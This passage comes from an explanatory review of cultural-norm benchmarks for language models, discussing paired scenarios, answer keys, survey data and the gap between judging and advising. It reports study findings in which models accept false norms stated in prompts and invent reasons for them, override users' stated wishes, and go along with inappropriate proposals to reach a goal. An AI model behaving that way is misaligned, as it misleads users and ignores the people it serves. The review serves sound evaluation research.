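| Country only | 70.4 | 99.6 | 5.7 | 71.9 |
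| With contradictory norms | 70.1 | 86.9 | 85.4 | 25.6 |
| With contradictory norms and requests | 70.6 | 90.7 | 82.7 | 100.0 |

Country-only training improved the model's answers about countries but made it even more likely to accept false norms. Training with contradictory norms fixed that, including for eight countries left out of training, but the model then gave advice that went against people's wishes when those wishes were unusual. If a host asked a guest to keep their shoes on, the model would often advise the guest to take them off. Gemma and Qwen developed the same problem.

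Adding requests to the training data solved the problem for Llama, at least for requests worded much like the training examples. The researchers did not test false claims phrased as requests.

Another result suggests that the second version of Llama learned to do more than check norms against countries. When the researchers removed the country from the test prompts, leaving no named country to check the norm against, the model gave the documented answer 80.0% of the time with a true norm and 80.4% with a contradictory one. With neither a norm nor a country, it gave that answer 63.6% of the time.

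The scenes may sometimes contain clues to the country, or the true norms may sound more plausible than DeepSeek's reversals, which could also have telltale wording. Any of these would let a model reject false norms without knowing the local custom, so the 85.4% probably overstates how often it used that knowledge.

### Naming a country and hinting at one

When a test compares answers to a scene with and without a country, the version without one may not have a single correct answer. If the answer key still uses the original country's norm for that version, the test partly measures whether the model assumes that country.

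Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, made this comparison on NormAd's Yes and No stories. Naming the country raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.5% but lowered GPT-5's from 59.2% to 53.7%. They suggest that heavily tuned models fall back on Western defaults and respond less to country names. That might explain why GPT-5 didn't improve, but not why its accuracy fell, since a model that ignored the country would keep the same score.

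When given the country, GPT-5 also scores only slightly better than guessing, while the newer GPT-5.6 Luna scored 80% on such stories in the later NormAd audit. These are different models, but the gap is large enough that GPT-5's prompt and answer format need checking before anyone draws conclusions about its cultural knowledge.

A graded series of hints can show more than a single comparison. In their June 2026 study of measurement units, Miao and colleagues varied the same basic conversation across ten countries and six strengths of cue:

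1. The user asks the question with no earlier conversation.
2. A conversation comes first but contains no deliberate cultural hints.
3. The conversation contains one hint and stops there.
4. It contains two hints and stops after the second.
5. It contains both hints and continues to its natural end.
6. The user says which country they come from, in an otherwise neutral conversation.

The models needed more hints to choose the right unit than to identify the user's country. Stating the country outright narrowed this gap for every model except Llama, which often failed to connect the country with its units even when told the country.

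At the first level, which gives no hints, models that guessed a country tended to guess the United States, yet they mostly answered in metric units. A model's guess about the user's nationality doesn't necessarily predict which conventions it will follow, so it can be misleading to talk about a single cultural default.

That default can also inflate scores. Celsius is the usual unit in nine of the ten countries, so a model that always answered in Celsius would get 90% of the temperature questions right without using any hint. Reporting results for American users separately would reveal this.

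### Changing the language

A language can hint at a country without naming it, although French or English alone leaves many possibilities. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked questions in English or in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali, with or without a statement that the user lived in a particular country. The questions covered likely names and cities as well as broader cultural knowledge. The researchers ran each question with the options in both orders so that a preference for the first option would not affect the scores.

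The models usually scored more than 10 points higher in English with the country stated than in the local language without it. This comparison changes both the language and the country information, so it can't show how much either one matters. To separate the two effects, researchers can use the crossed design to compare prompts in the same language with and without the country.

Adding one local word to the start of a prompt, such as the name of a dish or currency, closed much of the gap. Designers therefore need to watch for local details in scenes meant to have no country. If Jun pays for something in yuan, that may have much the same effect as saying he is in China. Stating the country also made the models' short stories more alike and more stereotyped. All seven models in the study are now old, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

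*Robustness of Cultural Norm Reasoning Under Language and Context Perturbations*, an ICML 2026 study, tested language changes on NormAd scenarios. It covered 12 models from Cohere, Alibaba and Google, three countries and five language conditions, with 55,000 generated answers. Changing the language changed 9% to 14% of the models' answers, but about as many went from wrong to correct as from correct to wrong.

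Some of those changes may be chance flips of the kind described earlier. Running the original prompts twice would measure how often these occur. The balanced result also differs from TaarofBench, where Persian prompts produced large gains. This may be because the TaarofBench models had to write a polite reply, and writing in Persian may bring out Persian habits more readily than judging a story in Persian does.

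The same study found much larger effects from changing the stated rule. Adding an explicit description of the norm raised accuracy by 17.8 points over naming only the country. Adding a rule that did not apply to the scenario lowered accuracy by 24.5 points, more than any other change.

The loss suggests that models often try to use a rule just because it is in the prompt. But a model that answers "neither" when given an irrelevant rule may be correctly following NormAd's definition of a Neutral story. That answer would count as an error only if the prompt included an instruction to judge the story by the country's customs and ignore irrelevant rules.

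### When to follow the rule in the prompt

NormAd's rule version gives the model a rule without a country and rewards it for applying the rule, while CultureLens rewards it for following a true norm and for resisting a contradictory one. A model that always follows the prompt would do very well on NormAd's rule version but get every contradictory-norm record in CultureLens wrong. If it instead ignored stated rules, it would resist false ones but also miss useful corrections and the wishes of the people in the scene.

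The CultureLens prompt doesn't make clear which response is expected. It places the party in Indonesia and then states that people open gifts immediately, which could be a false claim about Indonesia or a fact about this particular party. The two-option prompt encourages the second reading by including an instruction to use any cultural context provided.

Qwen often seems to have read the stated norm as a condition of the scenario. It did so in all 12 of the wrong answers sampled. In four of them, it also noted that the country's usual practice was different, so those four are hard to attribute to ignorance of that practice.

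Llama more often treated the false norm as true and produced made-up reasons for it, such as that Spanish men avoid shaking hands with the left hand because people consider it unclean. The instruction to use the context can't explain all the failures either, because accuracy still fell sharply with the free-answer prompt, which didn't include that instruction.

A fair test should tell the model what kind of statement it is reading. Jun's story can show the difference. Suppose Mei hands him a wrapped present at his home in Chengdu, and the model has to say what he should do with it. Each version adds one sentence:

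| Added sentence | What it tells the model | What Jun should do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing beyond the scene | Put the present aside |
| "In Jun's family, everyone opens presents at once." | The rule in this household | Open it |
| "Mei asks Jun to open it now." | What the giver wants | Open it |
| "A travel blog says that people in China open presents at once." | A claim that may be wrong | Put it aside |
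| "Guests in China traditionally leave a little food on the plate." | A custom that does not apply here | Put it aside |

For the family rule, the prompt should state that the added sentence is true of this household. For the travel blog, it should state that the claim may be wrong and that the model should answer according to the usual custom in China. The same warning must also appear with true claims, or a model could learn to reject every claim that comes with it.

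If the answer choices include "neither", the prompt also needs to define it, as the NormAd audit recommends.

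## Whose norm counts as the correct answer

An instruction to follow the usual custom in China works only if people in China broadly agree on what the custom is. Both versions in a pair need such agreement, because each must have one correct label, and a dispute about either label makes the pair unusable.

### Custom against personal preference

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) studied what people and models choose when a custom conflicts with a personal preference. Their framework, PACT, consists of short scenarios with two options each. In one scenario, a guest is finishing dinner with a family in Ukraine while the host watches. The guest can follow the recorded custom by eating everything and complimenting the host, or follow their own preference by leaving some food to show satisfaction.

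PACT takes its customs from NormAd and from CultureAtlas, a collection that draws on Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote the competing preferences. The researchers then varied the two people's countries, ages and genders, and which of them favoured the custom, to produce 318,720 items. No item has an official answer. Mistral 7B almost always followed the custom, while Llama 3.1 8B often allowed the preference, and PACT doesn't treat either pattern as more correct.

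The researchers also put 63 scenarios to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants said what they would do and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. The last column of the table shows the share who chose the more common answer.

| Setting of the scenario | Would follow the custom | Judged the custom appropriate | Agreement |
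|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own country | 66.0% | 69.3% | 80–81% |
| A nearby country | 74.5% | 77.7% | 89–91% |
| A distant country | 79.3% | 73.9% | 88–89% |

People agreed least about their own country. Borah and colleagues suggest that familiarity makes a custom seem more negotiable. The survey's instructions, which labeled one option as following the local custom, may also explain part of the gap. Someone who knows nothing about Nepal has little else to go on, so high agreement about foreign countries may be deference to that label.

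The same instructions told participants which option the researchers regarded as the local expectation. For their own country, participants still said in three out of ten judgments that most people would consider the other option appropriate.

Even the 80% is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Results for single scenarios are often 20%, 80% or 83.3%, which suggests that only five or six people answered each one. If a country were evenly divided between two answers, the larger side in a random group of five would still contain 69% of the group on average.

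Some answers also depended on whether participants were asked what was appropriate or what they would do. In one Brazilian scenario, a host offers coffee to somebody who avoids caffeine late in the day. Of the Brazilians asked, 80% said accepting was appropriate, but only 20% would have accepted. Either answer could be defended as correct in a benchmark. Even for the rule about eating with the right hand in India, a stock example in cultural tests, half of those asked would have used whichever hand was convenient.

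Such disagreement has a larger effect when both versions of a scenario are scored jointly. Suppose that 80% of a community accepts the label of each version, and that accepting one label is independent of accepting the other. A randomly chosen member then has only a 64% chance of matching both labels. A model with 90% pair accuracy on that benchmark would match the answer key more often than the average community member.

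How much models' answers vary seems to be a poor guide to which customs people dispute. Borah and colleagues had models answer as people of various countries, ages and genders, and checked whether the answers varied more on scenarios that divided human participants. The highest correlation was 0.24. In a scenario set on an Argentine bus, for example, 73% of participants would have kept their seat for comfort instead of offering it to someone, but none of the models chose that option.

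### Ninety societies on one scale

Researchers can use a survey to measure how much societies differ without first deciding what is acceptable in each. For *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies on 150 combinations of a behaviour and a situation. Participants answered on a six-point scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate).

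*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (September 2026) compares these ratings with four models' estimates. The researchers named a society and a scenario, asked each model five times for the average rating people there would give, and averaged the answers.

| Model | Spread between societies, as a share of the real spread | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios within a society | Average error, in scale points |
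|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The models were good at ranking behaviours within a society but poor at working out which societies mind a given behaviour more. They also made the societies look less than half as different as they are. General caution about using the scale can't explain this, because within each society the models spread their ratings of the scenarios 33% to 58% more widely than the survey did.

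Accuracy varied with the behaviour. For GPT-5, the correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing but only 0.07 for talking. The researchers suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, though with only 15 behaviours this is tentative. If they are right, models would tend to be less accurate about cultural differences over ordinary conduct, which is what etiquette benchmarks mostly cover.

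Accuracy also varied by society. The average correlation within a society was 0.86 to 0.91 in the West and 0.76 to 0.79 in Africa. Errors were smaller in more developed societies even after the researchers adjusted for each model's overall strictness or leniency. But most of that advantage disappeared once they accounted for how unusual a society's norms were and how widely its ratings ranged, so it may not come from better knowledge of rich countries.

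Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a useful test because people in both answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models recovered the differences between the two countries, whether prompted in English or Arabic. In a wider test of 16 societies, prompting in the local language removed between 22% and 69% of the shrinkage.

When the prompt named no society, the models' ratings were closest to their own estimates for the United States in three cases out of four, and those estimates ranked second in the fourth. The ratings were not especially close to Americans' actual answers, which ranked between 4th and 24th in similarity among the 90 surveyed societies. "American default" is therefore a loose term for the models defaulting to their own estimates of American answers.

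It is also unclear whose norms the survey measures, because about 70% of participants were students and the average age was 28. The averages for students alone were almost identical to those for all participants, but this offers little reassurance because students make up most of the sample. Better evidence comes from three questions about values, on which the societies' averages correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those from nationally representative surveys.

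An average can also be a view that few people hold. The researchers compared how far each model's ratings and individual participants' own ratings were from a society's averages. In a typical society, Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than 82% of participants and GPT-5.4 came closer than 46%. Participants were giving their own opinions, not estimating the average, so the comparison doesn't test who knows the average better. It does show how far members of a society can be from the average that is treated as its norm.

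### How a cut-off creates an opposition

The scale has no neutral answer, so a designer might label every average above zero "acceptable" and every average below zero "unacceptable". The next table applies this rule to ratings of the same behaviour by 100 people in each of three invented societies.

| Society | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +2.5 | Average | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
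| A | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 20 | 10 | +0.1 | Acceptable |
| B | 10 | 20 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | −0.1 | Unacceptable |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 60 | +1.9 | Acceptable |

In society A, 55 out of 100 people approve, and in society B, 45 do. Their averages differ by only 0.2 points on a five-point scale, but they get opposite labels, so a designer could mistake them for a good country pair. A and C get the same label, although their averages differ by nine times as much.

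The labels for A and B would also be unstable. The survey had a median of 54 ratings for each society and scenario. With samples of that size, the averages for A and B would typically be off by about 0.2 points, and repeating the survey would reproduce both labels less than half the time.

Binary labels can hide a model's errors as well. Suppose two societies' true averages are +0.5 and −0.5, and a model halves the gap, estimating +0.25 and −0.25. Both labels are still correct. If the true averages are +1.5 and −0.3, the same halving gives +1.05 and +0.15, and the second label is wrong because the estimate is positive. The model's accuracy falls only in the second case, although it made the same kind of mistake in both.

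### The anthropological criticism

AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, object to fixed answers on more general grounds. They reviewed 20 handpicked benchmarks and sorted them by how they treat culture: as facts to recall, as preferences that a group shares, as something people perform in a particular situation, or as a source of stereotypes. They conclude that most prominent benchmarks treat culture as fixed facts or uniform preferences, whereas anthropologists study it as something that people argue over and remake in daily life. On that view, a test that treats disagreement as noise leaves out part of the culture it is meant to cover.

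The review lists six faults:

- Online sources overrepresent Western, urban users.
- Countries stand in for cultures.
- A few annotators stand in for a whole group.
- Survey scales oversimplify moral judgments.
- Benchmarks assume a consensus.
- Questions lack social and historical context.

In their review, AlKhamissi and colleagues fault six benchmarks, including NormAd and *Moral Stories*, for treating majority votes as the truth. This isn't quite right for those two, because their labels began with whoever wrote the story. That arguably strengthens the criticism, since a writer's label doesn't show how many people would dispute it. The review also doesn't fault NormAd for treating countries as cultures, although NormAd assigns every norm to a country.

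AlKhamissi and colleagues want benchmarks to record disputes, allow several correct answers, use continuous scales and let community members decide which disagreements matter. They don't test how much these changes would affect any model's score. Their argument also doesn't show that every norm is in dispute. Eriksson and colleagues cite earlier research in which people within a society generally agreed on how appropriate a behaviour was in a given situation. PACT probably found more disagreement because it deliberately sets each custom against a plausible reason to ignore it.

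### Faults that paired fairness tests share with norm pairs

The pair format has produced bad labels before. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four benchmarks that use paired sentences to test language technology for stereotypes. Of the about 100 pairs checked from each, between 0% and 58% were free of faults, depending on the benchmark. The title refers to an item that opens with somebody who likes "Norweigan salmon" and continues with one of two sentences about an exchange student. The benchmark labels this item as a test of a stereotype about race.

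Blodgett and colleagues expect many of these faults wherever people build contrasting pairs to measure harms. Norm pairs have a different purpose, so only some of the faults apply to them.

| Fault | Example from the fairness tests | Does it affect norm pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| Several changes at once | "He is Asian and nerdy" against "She is white and outgoing" | Yes. Nobody can tell which change produced the answer. |
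| No real contrast | Two sentences that both express a stereotype | Yes. Both actions may be acceptable, as with a clean plate in Cairo. |
| Groups of different kinds | Lawyers against black people | Yes, if an edit replaces a country with, say, a religion. |
| A broad belief attached to a narrow group | A belief about Asians in an item about a Vietnamese man | Yes. A custom from northern Ethiopia may not hold in the south. |
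| An illogical version | A man who is rich "so he had very little money" | Yes. Moving Thanksgiving to China has a similar effect. |
| Names that stand for groups | Julius against Tom | Yes. A host called Jun could live in Singapore or Toronto. |
| Words of unequal frequency | A builder's wheelbarrow against a builder's wheelchair | Mainly when a test compares the probabilities of sentences. |
| No difference in power | A Scottish horse against an American one | No. A norm pair doesn't need a disadvantaged group. |
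| An ideal score of 50% | A fair model should prefer the stereotype half the time | No. A norm pair is supposed to have a correct answer. |

The most serious fault is an unclear key term, which is harder to see in any single pair. The fairness benchmarks often lacked a clear definition of "stereotype". Norm benchmarks have the same problem with "acceptable", which could refer to what people do, what they approve of or what a guidebook recommends. The correct answer can depend on which meaning is used, as the Brazilian coffee scenario shows.

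A benchmark that counts every pair once also gives minor and serious breaches equal weight, so misjudging the wrong wrapping paper lowers the score as much as misjudging an insult at a funeral.

### What designers can reply

One defence is to define the correct answer as whatever a named reference work records, as NormAd and CultureLens do with Cultural Atlas. This gives the score a clear meaning, and anyone who doubts a label can look it up. But the score then measures agreement with that source, which isn't the same as knowing what people in Egypt or Peru think. The source can also go out of date. Eriksson and colleagues compared their results with data from twenty years earlier and found that norms had become more permissive overall but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour.

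Designers can also let the user supply the norm. If the prompt states that Jun's family opens presents at once, the model doesn't need to know who speaks for China. This works well for testing an assistant that serves one household or company, but it tests whether the model follows a stated rule, not whether it knows the culture. It also doesn't resolve the many PACT scenarios in which the guest and the host want different things, because a rule supplied by the guest doesn't bind the host.

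#### Graded labels

Graded labels replace "acceptable" and "unacceptable" with the average rating or the share of people who approve. For a pair, let m₁ and m₂ be the community's average ratings of the two versions, and x₁ and x₂ the model's estimates. The model's error about the size of the contrast is

|(x₁ − x₂) − (m₁ − m₂)|.

Suppose a model estimates +0.1 for both Society A and Society B. It fails the pair under binary scoring, but its error on this measure is only 0.2 points. A model that rates everything half a point too strictly has no error on this measure, so its individual ratings also need checking.

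This removes the false opposition between A and B, and it would expose a model that shrinks real differences. But a community that doesn't care and one split between delight and outrage can both average zero, so an average still can't distinguish them. Publishing the full distribution of answers solves that problem.

The main drawback of graded labels is the number of people they require. If opinion is evenly split, the estimated share of people who approve has a standard error of 16 percentage points with a panel of ten and 7 points with a panel of 54. Graded labels also don't settle whom to ask. If the panel consists only of students, enlarging it gives a more precise estimate of students' opinions but doesn't make it representative of other groups.

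#### Agreement thresholds

Designers who want to keep binary labels can discard the scenarios on which annotators disagree. How well this works depends on the size of the panel. Three annotators choosing between two labels always produce a majority, so requiring one removes nothing. If all three must agree, a scenario based on a norm that 30% of the community rejects would still be kept 37% of the time. If at least nine out of ten annotators must agree, that scenario would be kept only 15% of the time, while one based on a norm that 5% reject would be kept 91% of the time.

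The annotators must also come from the culture. PACT's participants agreed more about other countries than about their own, so a panel of foreigners could pass more scenarios because its members knew less.

Keeping only undisputed norms makes the labels more reliable but changes what the benchmark covers. In PACT, support for the custom was stronger in scenarios about food, hospitality, greetings and workplace etiquette, while people were more divided over gifts, public etiquette and privacy. A strict threshold would therefore give a benchmark a larger share of scenarios about table manners and greetings, and might remove the one about Jun's present. The remaining norms are probably also the ones stated most plainly in guidebooks, which could make the test easier for models.

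An agreement threshold removes norms that are changing and norms on which groups within a country differ. Suppose that nearly everyone over 60 expects guests to leave some food, and nearly everyone under 30 expects them to finish it. A panel of both age groups would split, and the designer would discard the scenario, although each group has a firm answer. Stating the host's age in the story could make the scenario usable, and two versions that differ only in that age would make a good minimal pair.

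Other disputes have no such hidden variable, but a model that advises people will still encounter them. A good answer in those scenarios might be that people disagree, which a binary test would mark as wrong. A designer who applies a threshold should publish how many scenarios it removed and on which topics, and keep the removed ones as a separate set with graded labels.

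## Judging a scenario and acting in one

A model that gets both of Jun's stories right has judged someone else's conduct. People more often want a language model to tell them what to do with a present, or to write the thank-you note. Several benchmarks test both judging and acting, so they offer some evidence on whether models that judge well also act well.

### Recognising whom a norm binds

ScopeBench, which Liang and colleagues published in November 2026, covers the scope of norms, meaning whom they bind. Of its 3,323 norms, 975 are labeled "universal", such as the ban on torture, and the other 2,348 are each specific to one of 49 countries. Three annotators reviewed each of 4,345 candidate norms, and the researchers kept a norm if at least two annotators accepted its proposed label.

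A model that applies a specific norm to everyone commits inflation, and one that treats a universal norm as local commits deflation. Assigning a specific norm to the wrong country is displacement. The researchers gave 21 models four tasks:

| Task | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Classification | Labels a norm universal or specific |
| Joint attribution | Picks the norm's origin from four countries, "universal" and "none of the above" |
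| Separate attribution | Says, in a separate prompt for each of the four countries, whether the norm is specifically tied to it |
| Misstatements | Reads a statement that gets a norm's scope wrong and says whether it is accurate |

The most common error depended on the format. Each cell below gives the percentage of universal norms that a model deflated, followed by the percentage of specific norms that it inflated.

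| Model | Classification | Joint attribution | Separate attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70.0 / 3.4 | 19.5 / 5.4 | 0.2 / 10.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.8 / 4.2 | 7.7 / 5.1 | 0.1 / 10.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.5 / 3.1 | 18.4 / 1.8 | 1.4 / 33.0 |

In classification, 14 of the 21 models had a higher rate of deflation than inflation, while in separate attribution all 21 had a higher rate of inflation. Someone who tested GPT-4.1 in only one of these formats could conclude that it treats almost everything as local or almost nothing as local, depending on the format.

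Part of the reversal comes from the scoring. In separate attribution, a "yes" to any country other than the source counts as inflation. But saying that an Indonesian custom also belongs to Malaysia doesn't imply that it binds everyone, and the attribution may be correct. The same "yes" counts as displacement, so this format can't distinguish the two errors.

Models also differ in how readily they answer yes. Llama 4 Maverick wrongly accepted at least one country for 33% of specific norms, but it recognised the true source for 66%. GPT-5.4's rates were 10% and 45%. Maverick's higher inflation rate may therefore reflect a lower threshold for answering yes more than a poorer ability to judge a norm's scope.

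Some of the deflation is also debatable, because nearly half of the universal norms come from ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101, two English-language collections of everyday moral judgments. A model that calls some of these norms culture-specific may be right.

#### Six good classifiers that accept false statements

For the misstatement task, GPT-5.5 turned the norms into 5,671 plausible statements with the wrong scope. It also graded models' assessments of these statements, marking a reply as harmful if it accepted the statement, or if it found an error but gave further wrong guidance.

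Six Llama and Mistral models had classified at least 97% of the norms correctly but replied harmfully to 40–42% of the statements. GPT-4.1 had classified only 77% correctly but replied harmfully slightly less often, to 38% of the statements. Across all 21 models, the correlation between classification accuracy and harmful replies was 0.09. Liang and colleagues conclude that knowing a norm's scope and acting on it are separate abilities.

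The result shows that a model can score high in one format without scoring high in another. It is weaker evidence about how models act, because answering "Is this statement culturally accurate?" also requires a judgment, not an action. With only 21 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.50, and the six good classifiers come from just two groups of models with very similar results.

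Every statement in the task is also meant to be false, so a model that treated every statement as false could do very well. Pairing each misstatement with a correct statement about the same norm would expose such a model.

#### One model as writer and judge

GPT-5.5 may also have written statements that are true. To produce deflation, it was told to present a universal norm as if it came from one culture or were unique to it. A statement that people in Norway consider it wrong to betray a friend, for example, would be accurate even though people elsewhere agree. To produce displacement, it moved a norm to another country in the same region, where people may well follow it too.

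A model that calls such a statement accurate is right. But the grading prompt says the statement contains a deliberate error, so GPT-5.5 will probably grade the correct reply as harmful. The results fit this explanation. GPT-5.5 graded models' replies as harmful for 2–17% of the inflation statements, which claim that everyone must follow some local custom and are plainly false, compared with 44–87% of the deflation statements and 41–71% of the displacement statements.

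To check the grading, the researchers compared GPT-5.5 with human graders on a sample of 200 replies and found 87% agreement. Two models from other companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok-3, also ranked the 21 models almost identically. However, these graders all used the same rubric, so their agreement can't show whether the statements were false. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they checked how the replies were graded, not how the statements were written. People from the countries concerned would have to review the statements.

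### Choosing, judging and advising

*CultureForest* (June 2026) comes closer to testing conduct because it includes open-ended advice. Each of its 5,378 questions draws on three norms from the same country and topic. One of the four options follows all three and each of the others breaks at least one, so a model that recognises only one of the norms can still choose wrongly.

In the open-ended format, the model writes its own answer without being shown any options. A small model trained for this task then labels the answer as following each norm, breaking it, or doing neither. Scores run from −100 to 100, and doing neither is penalized half as much as breaking the norm.

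| Model | Picks the right option | Judges all four options correctly | Advice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92% | 51% | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 51% | 57 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94% | 25% | 51 |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 4% | 35 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 93% | 44% | 33 |

Mistral 7B almost never judged all four options correctly, but its advice scored slightly higher than Llama 4 Scout's. In the published scores for the 14 configurations of leading models, giving advice has a correlation of about −0.2 with picking an option and about 0.5 with judging all four options. The leading models' scores for picking an option vary too little to show much correlation, all lying within five points of each other, and 14 configurations are too few for a precise estimate. Still, if a designer can't test advice, the stricter judging format looks like the better substitute.

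*CultureForest* analyzed the answers of six leading models in detail. Their advice went against strict norms less than 1% of the time, and between 29% and 47% of the time it neither followed nor broke them. *CultureForest* attributes the advice that did neither to caution, though an answer may also omit a norm because it addresses another part of the situation.

A judgment pair can't detect this kind of failure because it describes the relevant act to the model, whereas a model giving advice has to bring it up itself. The gap between choosing and advising in CultureLens may have a similar cause.

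Missing knowledge doesn't explain all the errors. Putting the three norms into the prompt made models better at judging the options, but the gains levelled off as models got larger, and the ranking of the leading models stayed the same.

### Noticing a problem during a conversation

*SocialCC* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models notice a cultural problem when nobody points it out. Its 3,060 role-play scenarios cover 60 countries. In one, Jim from Thailand and Sasha from Morocco are planning overtime for a project, and their colleague Mary is Dutch. The model under test plays Sasha. Another model plays Jim and proposes working on 27 April, which is King's Day in the Netherlands.

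In the conversation, Jim first makes the proposal to see whether Sasha objects. He then asks whether it might be a problem, to see whether Sasha knows about the holiday. Finally, he makes a proposal that conflicts with a common Dutch value, the importance of leisure. Sasha gets full marks for agreeing on a schedule without causing a conflict.

| Model | Notices the problem | Knows the custom when asked | Reaches the goal without conflict |
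|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 58% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68% | 53% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 61% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 20% | 43% |

GPT-4o knew the most customs but noticed fewer than half of the problems. Wu and colleagues emphasise this gap between knowledge and behaviour, but GPT-4.1 and Llama show the opposite pattern. This is partly because a model can object for the wrong reason. In one scenario, a model avoided giving chrysanthemums to a Dutch patient because they are associated with death in China, and they happen to suggest mourning in the Netherlands too.

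The second stage is about a custom and the third is about a value, so the last two columns measure different things. We therefore can't tell from the table how often a model that knew a custom went on to respect it.

GPT-4.1 reached its goal in more than 99% of scenarios, but in 42% it did so by going along with something inappropriate. It nearly always failed by not objecting. Every scenario contains a problem, so a character who objected to every date and every flower would also look perceptive. A matched version in which Jim proposes an ordinary working day would reveal this. The models tested are old, and newer ones may behave quite differently.

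*Cultural Compass* (January 2026) includes such controls. Cheng and colleagues also varied the purpose of the request, whether the user challenges the norm, and whether the prompt names the country.

Naming the country had no consistent effect. For norms between people, it lowered Gemini 2 Flash's violation rate from 22% to 16%, left GPT-4o's at 15% and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 4% to 7%. A low violation rate doesn't necessarily mean good advice, because a model that doesn't mention what to do with a present can't give bad advice about it. A test of conduct should also count how often replies use the relevant norm.

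### What a single turn leaves out

A single-turn pair ends after the model's answer, but in real conversations users often add information or object. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who reveal their needs over several messages. One is a Malaysian Chinese father arranging a morning tea ceremony at a hotel for his child's wedding. In his third message, he mentions incense and tells the assistant it has missed the fire risk. The assistant then suggests how to raise the matter with the hotel manager and the family's elders.

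Repairing a mistake this way is a separate skill from avoiding it. Designers could test repair with pairs in which the user's objection is correct in one version and mistaken in the other. An assistant that gives in to every objection would fail the second version.

The wedding also involves conflicting norms, because the ritual may call for incense and the hotel may forbid open flames. Paired tests tend to leave out such cases because each version needs one correct answer. A good reply here would be a compromise, such as asking the hotel for a written list of the ritual items it allows.

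A scenario that mixes cultures raises the question of whose custom applies. In the overtime scenario, neither speaker is Dutch, but the Dutch holiday still matters. If Mei had grown up in a country where guests expect to see their present opened, Jun would have to weigh that expectation against the custom in Chengdu, where the story is set.

Sometimes the best response is a question. When Miao and colleagues gave models no clues to a user's country, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters responded better than one with 32 billion. The smaller model declined to guess, while the larger one named the United States 94% of the time.

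Pairs can test whether a model asks when it should:

> My host in Chengdu has just handed me a wrapped present. Should I open it now?

> My host has just handed me a wrapped present. Should I open it now?

The first question contains enough information to answer it. For the second, the model should say that customs differ and ask where the user is. A model that always asks or never asks will fail one of the two.

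### Coping with an unfamiliar culture

Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, argue that the ability to handle an unfamiliar culture matters more than knowing the norms of familiar ones. Region, religion, age and occupation combine into far more groups than any dataset can cover, and each group keeps changing, so a test of known cultures can't show how a model will serve everybody else. Results from *CultureForest* give this some support, since each leading model's advice score was 72 to 89 points higher for its best country than for its worst.

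Their position paper argues this with a thought experiment. Two pairs of friends, each pair split between two islands, exchange messages by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages without understanding them. It then cuts the cable and answers the friends on one island in place of those on the other. This works until a new pair arrives with a different shared history.

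The octopus could deny that the newcomer's friend is there, which amounts to refusing service. It could keep using the old patterns, but the newcomer would soon find the replies incoherent. It could also stop to listen at fixed intervals, but new people may arrive between them. Saha and colleagues compare this option to fine-tuning models on curated cultural data. They prefer an octopus that notices when the pattern has changed, keeps the conversation going and learns the new pattern from a few examples.

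An AI system needs "variational awareness", a rough sense of how much the answer to a question varies between groups. It must also be able to explain what it doesn't know and get the missing information from the user with few questions.

They propose measuring variational awareness through entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each possible answer. About two thirds of countries drive on the right, so with no country named, the uncertainty about which side people drive on should be about 0.92 bits. Once the question names Kenya, it should fall to zero. A model that answers "right" with 99% probability when no country is named starts at only 0.08 bits, a sign that it treats one convention as the default.

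In a demonstration, Llama 3.1 8B was asked 25 questions about five countries. Naming the country reduced the model's uncertainty for only 24% of the questions about Iran and at most 48% of those about any other country. On average, naming the country increased its uncertainty for every country except the United States.

This is a very small test of one old model. All five countries are well documented, so the test can't show how a model handles an unfamiliar culture. The measure also ignores whether the answer is correct, so a model that became wrongly certain that Kenyans drive on the right would score well.

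A more basic objection is that asking the user helps only if the user knows the answer. Users can answer questions about their own customs, but a visitor who wants to know what to do with a present in Chengdu can't tell the assistant what the host expects, so the assistant has to know or look it up. Even asking a useful question takes some knowledge, because a model that had never come across people putting presents aside would have no reason to ask about it. The ability to cope with unfamiliar cultures can therefore supplement knowledge of norms but not replace it.

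### Does training on pairs teach norms or the format?

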